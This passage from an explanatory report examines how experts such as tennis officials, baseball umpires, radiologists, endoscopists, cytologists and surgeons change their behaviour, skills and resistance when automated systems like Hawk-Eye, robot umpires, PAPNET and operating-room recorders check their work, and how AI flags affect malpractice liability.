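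Without challenges, officials were wrong about a third of the time when a ball landed within 20 mm of the line. At this distance, they misjudged 40% of the fastest quarter of ordinary shots but only 25.7% of the slowest quarter of serves, even though those serves were faster, so speed alone does not explain the errors. Serves may be easier to judge because officials know when one is coming and roughly where it will land.

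Challenges changed the kind of mistake that officials made. They wrongly called "in" on 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line when there were no challenges, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with challenges. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, from about 40% according to the published figures. That fall alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line probably isn't.

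Almog and colleagues think officials called more of the doubtful balls in because a mistaken "out" call causes more trouble than a mistaken "in" call. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. But a mistaken "out" call stops a rally that should have continued. The umpire then has to award the point or replay it, depending on whether the other player could have returned the ball. The players may dispute that decision too.

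The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls in. The increase was 11.5 percentage points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "in" call, they shifted towards calling close balls out by 6.7 percentage points, but this could be chance.

Officials may also have learned that they were calling too many balls out. Without challenges, they miscalled 40% of balls just inside the line and 25% of those just outside it. With challenges, they miscalled about 36% and 34%. An official who wanted only to be accurate might have made the same adjustment.

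Another weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the matches without challenges came first. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they could observe both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Fewer mistakes, or different ones?

The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line, before any adjustment for differences between the matches.

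| | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Ball out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes by officials | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, officials' own error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when players could challenge calls, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye might correct them. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, which are some of the hardest calls, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, while it fell slightly on serves that landed a little further away.

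Counting only the reversed calls would badly underestimate the officials' mistakes, because players' challenges corrected only 28% of those mistakes, or about 3.4 per 100 of these calls. Officials made wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls equally often, but reversed "in" calls outnumbered reversed "out" calls by about three to two.

Experts who make fewer mistakes can still do more harm if they make more of the worse kind. Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' change in behaviour reduces Hawk-Eye's value if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. In medicine, a missed cancer can easily be more than four times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. A radiologist who responded to AI checks by ordering far fewer unnecessary scans but missing a few more cancers could therefore do more harm than before.

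### Balls and strikes in baseball

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge these calls. An automated system then makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and, as in tennis, loses one only if the call stands.

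Cameras can measure where a pitch went, but the league still had to decide what counts as a strike. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this decision as one of the major hurdles. Early versions of the system followed the rulebook closely and produced calls that players found unfamiliar. The league settled on a flat rectangle that is as wide as home plate and varies in height with the batter's height.

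This makes it hard to compare umpires' accuracy before and after the change. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the website now scores umpires against the new zone and no longer allows a margin of tolerance. It estimates that the stricter standard adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pitches. An umpire who makes the same calls as before could therefore score worse in 2026.

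To avoid this problem, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, measured 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026 against the same zone. They separated where umpires drew the boundary between balls and strikes from how consistently they applied it. An umpire who moves the boundary inwards calls fewer wrong strikes but more wrong balls. Applying the boundary more consistently can reduce both kinds of error.

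In 2026, umpires shrank the strike zone they called by more than expected from the trend in earlier years, but their consistency improved no faster than before. The table shows how often their calls on pitches near the edge disagreed with the 2026 zone.

| Type of pitch | Wrong strikes, 2015–25 | Wrong strikes, 2026 | Wrong balls, 2015–25 | Wrong balls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
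| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

For fastballs, the overall error rate near the edge fell from 27.1% to 19.9%. For changeups, wrong strikes fell by half, but wrong balls rose by more than a third. Umpires had been getting more consistent for years, so the challenges may not explain the drop for fastballs. Some of the earlier "wrong" strikes may also have been correct under the zone then in force. Because the new zone and the challenges arrived together, Lee and colleagues can't tell which of them made umpires move the boundary.

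Umpires also reacted to individual corrections. When the system showed that an umpire had drawn one edge of the zone too tightly, he tended to call more strikes at that edge for the rest of the game. The effect was no longer detectable by the start of his next game, although the data can't rule out a small one. *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also reports that umpires can move their threshold within a game when the pressure from challenges comes more from one side.

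Some of the umpires' biases changed more than others. Before 2026, they tended to favour batters who had been chosen for All-Star games, but this advantage then shrank. They still called a larger strike zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes than when he had two strikes and no balls.

### Are players overconfident when they challenge?

Players challenge a call when they think the umpire was wrong. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first season and won 54% of them. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

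Batters lost slightly more than half of their challenges, but this doesn't show that they were overconfident. A player can sensibly challenge a call that he thinks was probably right if enough depends on it. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives the example of a call worth 0.3 runs, which is worth challenging if the player is at least 40% sure that it was wrong. This is the break-even point if losing a challenge costs a team 0.2 runs:

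0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

If a failed challenge did the same damage, a player would need to be 80% sure before challenging a call worth only 0.05 runs. A well-calibrated player would therefore lose many of his high-stakes challenges and win most of his low-stakes ones.

The results partly fit this pattern. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), covering the season up to June, shows that players won 46.5% of their challenges at the most important moments and about 54% of the rest. However, they won only 51.2% at the least important moments. They may have been overconfident there, but many of these moments probably came late in one-sided games, when a team has little reason to save its challenges.

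Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes how Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals accepted a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. He may have been sure that the umpire was right, or he may have had doubts but wanted to save the challenge.

A player's decision to challenge a call, like a clinician's decision to override, depends on both how confident they are and what they stand to gain or lose. A team could measure confidence alone by having its batters watch pitches in practice and say how sure they are that each one was a strike.

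### Does feedback improve calibration?

Umpires find out within seconds whether a challenged call was right. Doctors often never hear whether a diagnosis was correct, and may take silence as a sign that it was. If this makes them overconfident, regular feedback should help.

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom finished the experiment. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After each X-ray, one group received no feedback, another learned whether the diagnosis was right, and a third also received the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. The table treats a confidence rating of 6 as 60%, which is only a rough equivalent.

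| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Mean confidence on the next ten | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 49% | +8 points |
| Right or wrong | 64% | 65% | −1 point |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 64% | 68% | −4 points |

The interns who received no feedback were overconfident on average, and those who received it weren't. The second group was more confident than the first, but its accuracy was higher by an even larger margin. Its overconfidence seems to have disappeared because the interns had become better at reading X-rays.

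Staal and colleagues conclude that calibration improved, but they measured it with R², which shows how closely interns' confidence followed their accuracy, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). R² was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 for interns who learned whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who also received explanations, which is still a weak relationship. A group of interns could score 1 even if all of them overrated their accuracy by 30 points, so R² is closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration.

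Feedback made no difference to this measure on difficult X-rays, though only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult. Staal and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar pattern, in which feedback improved calibration on easy cases but not hard ones. The test also came immediately after the feedback, so it can't show whether the benefit would last longer than the adjustment umpires make after one of their calls is reversed.

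There is also little evidence about doctors treating real patients. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which trainee general practitioners diagnosed fictional cases and were slightly overconfident on average. The researchers note that the trainees might have judged themselves differently if their answers had carried consequences. They suggest that future studies ask doctors both how confident they are and whether they would consult a colleague.

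An AI second reader could give doctors far more feedback than they get now. But the Dutch interns learned from diagnoses that CT scans had confirmed, and an AI's opinion is less reliable than a confirmed diagnosis. The Berlin radiologists were right in most of their disagreements with the AI. If they had treated every flag as a correction, they would have learned to doubt many correct readings.

### Do experts lose skill when they rely on AI?

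Experts who work with AI may also become worse at working without it. *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills* (Cho, 2024) examined this possibility among baseball umpires. The best-known evidence from medicine is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres.

These centres introduced an AI program that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

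The endoscopists may have come to rely on the program to spot growths. But according to the review, patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients could also explain the fall. For instance, if doctors used the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages aren't directly comparable.

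| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | Not included | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial's results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so they don't prove that the Polish result was a fluke. AI also didn't help these endoscopists find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

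The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but almost all of this gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which endoscopists did the colonoscopies. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. The group also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

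AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that Polish trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study followed only six endoscopists.

An error rate measured while experts know that a machine will check them may therefore not apply when they work unchecked, and they may make different kinds of mistakes. A hospital can measure the unchecked rate by running the AI in shadow mode before introducing it. But if the Polish finding is right, that rate will become outdated once doctors start using the AI, and the hospital could underestimate how many growths they would miss if the software failed.

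## How have professions responded to being measured?

An expert who learns that a machine will check her work may change how she works, as the tennis officials did. She may also object to the check. Her motives don't determine whether the objection is sound. A pathologist who fears lawsuits has a reason to dislike a program that finds her mistakes, but the program may also be expensive and usually wrong.

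### PAPNET

American pathologists argued for much of the 1990s about PAPNET, the neural network that rechecked Pap smears. A smear contains thousands of cells, and perhaps only a few of them are abnormal. Technicians called cytotechnologists look for the abnormal ones under a microscope. After bad publicity about laboratories that had cytotechnologists read several hundred slides a day, a 1988 federal law limited them to 100. The law also required laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the smears they had called normal.

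In Vivo's *Smear Campaign* describes how PAPNET worked. A laboratory sent a smear it had called normal to a centre run by the manufacturer, Neuromedical Systems. A scanner there picked out the 128 cells most likely to be abnormal and recorded images of them on tape. The centre returned the slide and tape to the laboratory, where a cytotechnologist looked through the images. If any cell looked suspicious, she examined the slide again and could refer it to a pathologist. PAPNET did not make diagnoses, so the number of errors it uncovered depended partly on how people judged the cells it had picked.

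Some specialists welcomed being measured. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reports that in 1995 a committee advising the FDA unanimously agreed that PAPNET would help laboratories find more cancers and precancerous changes. The FDA approved PAPNET that November.

Laboratories that tried PAPNET got very different results. Ashfaq, Liang and Saboorian used it to recheck 2,238 smears in *Evaluation of PAPNET system for rescreening of negative cervical smears* (1995). Images from 91 smears looked suspicious, but a second look at the slides confirmed only five abnormalities, none worse than low-grade. They concluded that PAPNET adds little in a laboratory with good quality control.

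*Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) describes a larger test by Timothy O'Leary and colleagues at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, on 5,478 smears from Air Force personnel and their families. PAPNET led to a further review of 1,614 slides. A panel thought 448 of these might contain abnormal cells, but only six diagnoses changed, one for every 269 slides reviewed. All six changed to "atypical cells of undetermined significance", a category on which pathologists often disagree.

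| Study | Smears first called normal | Reclassified as abnormal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Leary and colleagues | 5,478 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Ashfaq and colleagues | 2,238 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Farnsworth and colleagues | 54,658 | 266 | 0.5% |
| Koss and colleagues | 9,666 | 127 | 1.3% |

The last row comes from *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, a 1997 study of ten laboratories by Koss, Sherman and colleagues. Its count excludes the "atypical" category, and O'Leary's team found nothing by that standard. The laboratories may have differed in how many abnormal smears they missed, or the reviewers may have differed in what they called abnormal.

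Koss and colleagues also examined earlier "normal" smears from 228 women who later turned out to have cancer or a serious precancerous condition. They found missed abnormalities in 72 of the women (32%), or 44 (19%) without the debatable categories. The women had about two earlier smears each, so the 1.3% rate in the table would have meant abnormalities in only about 3% of the women. A general tendency to call normal smears abnormal can't explain the difference, unless the reviewers knew whose smears they were reading.

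The third row comes from a laboratory in Sydney with no financial ties to the manufacturer. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, rechecked every smear that the laboratory had called normal over about eight months. Of the 266 smears that changed category, 17 moved to high-grade, and biopsies confirmed 15 of those. The cytologists had found about 460 high-grade smears unaided, estimated from a random sample of the smears they had called abnormal. They had therefore missed at least 4% of high-grade smears.

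Farnsworth and colleagues conclude that PAPNET detects more abnormal smears than manual screening does, which is true only if a laboratory uses both. When they ran PAPNET on a random sample of 1,022 abnormal smears, 112 were read as normal the second time, all of them low-grade or atypical. At that rate, PAPNET alone would have missed about 420 of the laboratory's 3,840 abnormal smears and found only 266 additional ones. Nobody settled which reading was right, though, so some of the missed smears may have been false alarms by the cytologists.

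A later trial, reported in *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* (French, 2004), also found PAPNET about as good as manual reading. Researchers had 21,747 smears read both ways. PAPNET produced four more correct detections and two more false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance.

Staff in Sydney put up little resistance to having PAPNET, a computer system, recheck their smears. Cytologists found it easy to use and got through about 126 smears a day with it, compared with 42 under the microscope, so the recheck added about a third to the work of screening a normal smear. Farnsworth and colleagues had the impression that the cytologists became more cautious when screening because they knew a computer would check them, but did not measure this.

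### Cost and scare tactics

In the United States, the strongest objection was price. Oncology News International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports an extra charge of $30 to $40 per smear for PAPNET and $8 to $12 for AutoPap, a rival system that laboratories could run themselves. The original test cost most laboratories $13 to $17, and Medicare paid them $7.15 for it, according to the College of American Pathologists' *CAP Letter to Congress* (1999). The College was asking Congress for higher payments and had reason to stress the shortfall, but a second check that cost about twice as much as the test was still a real problem.

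O'Leary and colleagues estimated that PAPNET cost between $5,825 and $33,781 for each additional abnormal smear it found. They thought the money would do more good if spent on bringing in women who were not having smears at all. The College made a similar point, saying that 80% to 85% of the women who died of cervical cancer had not had a smear for at least five years. This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't address the claim that laboratories were missing abnormal smears.

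In Sydney, where PAPNET was more productive, biopsies confirmed 22 high-grade lesions among the women whose smears it had reclassified. At $35 a smear, finding each lesion would have cost about $87,000. Whether that is too much depends on how many of the lesions would have become cancer before the woman's next smear.

The College also objected to the way Neuromedical Systems sold PAPNET. The company advertised to 30,000 gynaecologists and other doctors and planned to advertise directly to women, expecting them to pay about $35 themselves. In February 1996, the College complained to the FDA that the company was exaggerating laboratories' errors to scare women into asking for PAPNET. The College feared that some women would conclude that the Pap test didn't work and stop having it.

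Nobody knew how many abnormal smears laboratories missed, so it was hard to say who was exaggerating. PAPNET's supporters and rival companies spoke of miss rates of 25% or even 40%, while many pathologists put the rate for good laboratories at 5% to 7%. The CDC, the American public health agency, found published rates from under 1% to 93%. Some researchers had divided the errors by the number of negative smears instead of the number of abnormal ones. Others had counted changes to "atypical" as errors, or had not chosen the smears at random.

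Alan Nelson, who ran the company behind AutoPap, accused laboratories of overconfidence as well as error. He told In Vivo that laboratories whose directors considered them extremely accurate still missed one abnormal smear in four, and that "even people who think their quality is very high would be surprised." He may have been right, but he was selling a product meant to fix the problem, and the article cites no study in which directors estimated their own error rates.

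Some of the evidence for PAPNET also came from people who stood to gain from it. CancerNetwork's *Pap Smear Refined* describes a study of more than 16,000 smears in which PAPNET found ten times as many missed abnormalities as manual rechecking would have. Laurie Mango, a physician at PAPNET's maker, Neuromedical Systems, ran the study with two academics. Laboratory directors had good reason to wait for better evidence, especially since the makers of PAPNET and AutoPap had designed their trials so differently that no one could compare the two products.

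### Fear of lawsuits

Pathologists also had a financial reason to resist. In 1994, Pap smears and similar tests accounted for a third of malpractice cases about tissue and cell diagnoses, but 77% of the money paid out. If PAPNET became the standard of care that the law expects, a patient could sue a laboratory for not using it.

Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* quotes Jack Bierig, then the College's general counsel, as saying that PAPNET was definitely not the standard of care. He argued that the existence of a new technology creates no duty to use it, even if research shows it catches some errors. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists likewise told its members they did not have to adopt such systems and should consider them carefully first.

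Bierig's position was reasonable, since the evidence was mixed and the price was high. But some of the article's advice was more about protecting laboratories than patients. The article suggests offering PAPNET as an option and recording the patient's answer. Bierig said that a woman who had declined it would find it hard to claim damages for a missed abnormality. She would have had to decide whether to pay for a recheck without knowing how often her laboratory made mistakes.

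West Florida Medical Center Clinic in Pensacola considered PAPNET in 1997 but decided against it. Luci Bailly, its director of quality, had expected it to reduce the risk of lawsuits, but the clinic's pathologists were unenthusiastic, even though they admitted missing some abnormal smears. She reasoned that pathologists would have campaigned for PAPNET if it really were as good as it could be. The pathologists knew more about smears than anyone else at the clinic, but PAPNET would have checked their own laboratory's work, so their opinion was weaker evidence than she thought. The price was another reason to decline, since each patient would have had to pay about $40.

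Neuromedical Systems did not last long. Investors had valued it at $400 million, but it filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, and a competitor, AutoCyte, bid about $12 million for its intellectual property, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*. High costs probably did more to sink PAPNET than pathologists' pride. The company had lost $29 million in 1995 alone, and William Tench, a laboratory director in California who had tried both systems, chose AutoPap because it could recheck all his normal smears for half the price. (He owned shares in both companies.)

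Laboratories later automated, but they preferred machines that also saved work. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) describes a Kaiser laboratory in California that used AutoPap's successor. The system cleared about 20% of smears without human review, which helped with a shortage of cytotechnologists. In an earlier one-year study, it had also found 53 additional cases of high-grade or very early cancer.

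Titus also found that laboratories were reluctant to say how many more abnormal smears they were finding. David Wilbur, who headed the College's committee on cell diagnosis, said a large laboratory would not want to announce that it got 98% of its smears right, because trial lawyers would ask about the other 2%. He also said a big increase in detection would make him worry about how many smears the laboratory had misread in the past.

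Published results may be biased, because a laboratory that finds few errors can present them as a sign of quality, while one that finds many has a reason to keep quiet. Marshall Austin, a pathologist in Pittsburgh, said he had heard that laboratories where staff had been under pressure to read more slides were seeing "very dramatic increases" and no longer wanted to discuss them. His account is secondhand, and he named no laboratory and gave no figures.

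Pathologists' effort to influence how courts judged their mistakes is better documented. In 1998, the College and the American Society of Cytopathology published the guidelines on disputed Pap smears that Bierig helped to develop. Under the guidelines, a pathologist should review the smear without knowing the outcome before testifying that a laboratory made an error. In 2014, a US appeals court criticised the guidelines for intruding on questions about expert witnesses that courts should decide. Paxton reports that the College was stunned but kept the guidelines. Blinded review is the best protection against hindsight bias, so the guidelines are scientifically sound. They also make it harder for a patient to find an expert who can testify for her, and the College had an interest in that too.

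### Radiologists who score their colleagues

Radiologists have long graded one another's mistakes without AI. In RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who reads a patient's new scan also rates the report on an earlier one. A score of 1 means she agrees with it. Scores of 2 to 4 mean the first radiologist made a mistake, from one that is easy to make (2) to one that should almost never be made (4). By 2013, more than 10,000 radiologists had taken part, about a third of all radiologists in the US.

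O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, describe two ways peer review can undercount radiologists' errors. Radiologists often skip the review when they are busy, and probably skip the most complex cases. They may also score their colleagues too generously. In one study, researchers read the comments reviewers had written beside scores of 1 and found criticisms that should have earned the worse score of 2.

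O'Keeffe and colleagues tried to solve the first problem at a partnership of about 80 radiologists in Edmonton, Canada. Their software chose earlier scans at random and assigned each to one of ten reviewers to score the report. The reviewers still skipped 24% of the 2,241 cases they received, and one reviewer skipped 74% of theirs.

The reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the reports they did review. They gave a score of 2, for an understandable mistake, in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in other studies. O'Keeffe and colleagues think that some reviewers gave a 1, for agreement, despite minor disagreements. Lenient scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the scans included no CT or MRI, where such disagreements are more common.

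Reviewers found more serious mistakes in 0.6% of reports. This is far below the 4% to 5% in Aidoc's study but above the 0.14% in the Dutch chest X-ray audit, so nobody can say it is too low without knowing how many mistakes there were to find. None of the 385 mammogram reports received a critical score, which may be accurate. If cancer was as common as in the Swedish screening trial, those mammograms would include only two or three cancers, and there is a fair chance that the radiologists missed none of them.

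The partnership's radiologists seemed happy with the scheme. Of the 57 who answered a survey, 88% thought it was worthwhile and 79% thought the scores were appropriate. However, the reviewers had criticised only 12 reports, so at least 45 of the 57 had received no criticism. Their approval is weak evidence of how they would react to a system that found many more of their mistakes.

The partnership also presented selected mistakes at meetings and posted them on a secure website, and two thirds of the radiologists found the online cases valuable. An approach called peer learning keeps such discussions but drops the scores. Colleagues then have less reason to hide a disagreement, but the department no longer gets an error rate.

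An AI second reader would remove one source of leniency, because it can't choose to skip a busy colleague's difficult case. It would not remove leniency in judging who was right if a colleague still makes that judgment. The reviewer at Massachusetts General Hospital, who could see which reading was a colleague's, almost always sided with the colleague.

### Cameras in the operating room

Surgery leaves less for a second reader to examine, because surgeons' decisions usually go unrecorded. Teodor Grantcharov, a professor of surgery at Stanford, developed a recorder that captures the operating room with cameras and microphones, collects data from the anaesthesia monitors, and uses AI to analyse the results. It tracks, for example, how often someone opens the door and how many conversations are unrelated to the patient.

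In MIT Technology Review's *This AI-powered “black box” could make surgery safer* (2024), Grantcharov traces the idea for his surgical recorders to a video of one of his own operations some 25 years earlier. He had thought his performance was "spectacular", but the video showed rough technique, the wrong instruments, and an operation that took 90 minutes instead of 30. His account clearly describes overestimation, but it relies on his memory of a single operation, and he now sells the recorders.

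By 2024, almost 40 institutions in the US, Canada and western Europe had his system. MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reports that many doctors and nurses boycotted it. At one unnamed hospital, staff turned the cameras round or unplugged them. Some surgeons and other staff refused to work in rooms with the cameras.

The largest survey of objections comes from France, where few hospitals use recorders. For *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) received answers from 699 surgeons, anaesthetists and operating-room nurses, and from 132 patients.

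| Opinion | Surgical staff | Anaesthesia staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recorders would help education and training | 87% | 75% |
| Recorders would increase stress | 79% | 82% |
| Managers would use them for surveillance and control | 81% | 83% |
| Someone could use the data against staff | 78% | 76% |
| Would feel mistrustful in a room with a recorder | 54% | 63% |

Most staff therefore expected recorders to be useful but didn't trust them. Their answers are mainly predictions, because fewer than one in five people in each profession had worked with a recorder. Only 36% of the anaesthesia staff and 22% of the surgical staff who opened the questionnaire completed it, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to finish.

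Of the patients, 85% favoured recording. They were recruited through patient associations and more than a third had suffered complications, so they may have been keener on recording than most patients. Over 80% of staff worried about patients' privacy, compared with 67% of the patients themselves. Staff may understand the risks better, or they may find it easier to object on patients' behalf than on their own.

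Attitudes also vary between countries. A review, *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery*, describes a Danish survey in which staff were neutral or positive on average and a Canadian survey in which staff worried more about lawsuits. It adds that video usually helps staff who face legal claims. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* reports that in interviews at the Ottawa Hospital, patients and administrators were positive about recorders, while clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened.

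Some nurses have objected more strongly. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* reports a survey of 50 nurses at another hospital. One called the recorder a way to "punish team members", and another expected colleagues to become anxious and distracted, which could harm patients. But only nine nurses answered the question that prompted these comments, and not all nine answers were negative.

Nurses have also faced much broader monitoring. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported that their behaviour was tracked. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, tells the story of a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She can't find anyone with the power to override the AI that sets her shifts, and part of her complaint is that she spends much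 of her time correcting AI-written summaries. Neither this story nor the 65% figure is evidence that nurses object to having their clinical errors counted, which is a narrower kind of monitoring.

A stronger criticism of the recorders is that there is little evidence that they help patients. As of 2024, no large published study had shown that they reduce complications or save lives. Slosse and colleagues cite a study in which technical errors and communication failures fell significantly after a year of recording. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that patients did better. Celia Divino, chief of general surgery at Mount Sinai in New York, asked what surgeons are supposed to do with so much data.

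### The terms on which staff accepted recording

At the hospital where staff had sabotaged the cameras, surgeons took up to six months to get used to them. Staff began to trust the system more after managers met them one by one and explained that it disguises faces and voices and deletes recordings within 30 days. More than 95% of French staff called for formal consent, and an even larger share wanted clear rules about who owns the data and how they may be used.

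The suspicion had some basis. Until the recording is deleted, administrators can see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's record number. Anyone with those details and the operating schedule could work out who the surgeon was. Christopher Mantyh of Duke University Hospital, which has recorders in seven operating rooms, said that staff felt "Big Brother is watching".

Control over recordings has become a wider concern as doctors adopt AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. In *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, Lewis (2026) argues that hospitals should settle who controls the recordings before they require doctors to use the scribes.

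Once staff have these protections, hospitals tend to study the operating room rather than the individual surgeon. Duke uses its recorders to check whether patients get antibiotics on time and how long rooms stand empty between operations. O'Sullivan reports in *What Really Makes Surgery Safer* that Patricia Trbovich, a researcher in Toronto, uses such data to show that better systems, not just better surgeons, prevent harm.

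Anonymizing recordings of operations protects staff from unfair blame, but it also prevents hospitals from measuring whether a particular surgeon is overconfident, because they would have to ask her how well an operation had gone and compare her answer with the recording. Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital in Boston promises that neither the vendor nor its own review committee can identify anyone in the data. It also refuses all requests to view a recording, so a surgeon there who thinks her performance was spectacular can't check the video the way Grantcharov did.

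## What happens to the record of disagreements in law and discipline?

Many operating-room staff feared that someone could use recordings of their work against them. A log of disagreements with an AI carries the same risk, because it can show where the AI pointed and what the expert did next.

### One stored flag in a lawsuit

Suppose an AI program marks a spot on a woman's mammogram. The radiologist looks at it, decides it is harmless and reports the mammogram as normal. Eighteen months later, the woman learns that she has cancer in that breast, and she sues. In an American court, each side must then hand over relevant documents that the other requests, a process called discovery. Her lawyer asks for the images, the report and everything the AI produced.

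If the hospital kept the AI's mark and the cancer grew in the same place, the plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury that the AI marked the tumour and the radiologist ignored it. The jury may never hear about the marks she was right to dismiss. In the Dutch chest X-ray audit, the AI raised more than 100 unimportant flags for each flag that revealed a relevant miss.

The whole log is a bigger risk for the hospital than any single mark in it, because thousands of unresolved disagreements amount to a list of patients the hospital may have harmed and never checked on. A hospital that never compared the AI's output with its reports can truthfully say it didn't know about these patients.

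Nearly every US state has a law that keeps the records of medical peer-review committees out of malpractice cases, so that doctors can criticise each other's work frankly. This protection generally covers the committee's discussions and findings, but not the patient's medical record. A disagreement that the AI recorded during routine care is therefore harder to protect than a committee's later verdict on it. In 2004, Florida's voters removed much of the protection there by giving patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

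The privilege can also work against the radiologist. If a committee reviewed 100 flags she had dismissed and agreed with her on 95, that review might be her best defence. But some states bar both sides from using a committee's records, so the jury could see the one damaging mark and not the review.

### How mock jurors judge an ignored flag

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, as Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) points out, so researchers test jurors' reactions with invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other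 had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in their information about AI. The table shows results for the missed bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and some of its "normal" results are known to be wrong | About 33% |
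| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

In the third version, jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right, and he says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but jurors had some reason to judge her more harshly when the AI had found it. The AI's flag gave her a warning that a radiologist working alone would not have had. How much this should count against her depends on how often such flags are false. In Berlin, three quarters of the flags on scans that radiologists had reported as clear were false alarms. A hospital can tell a jury how often its own flags are false only if it has kept them and worked out which were correct.

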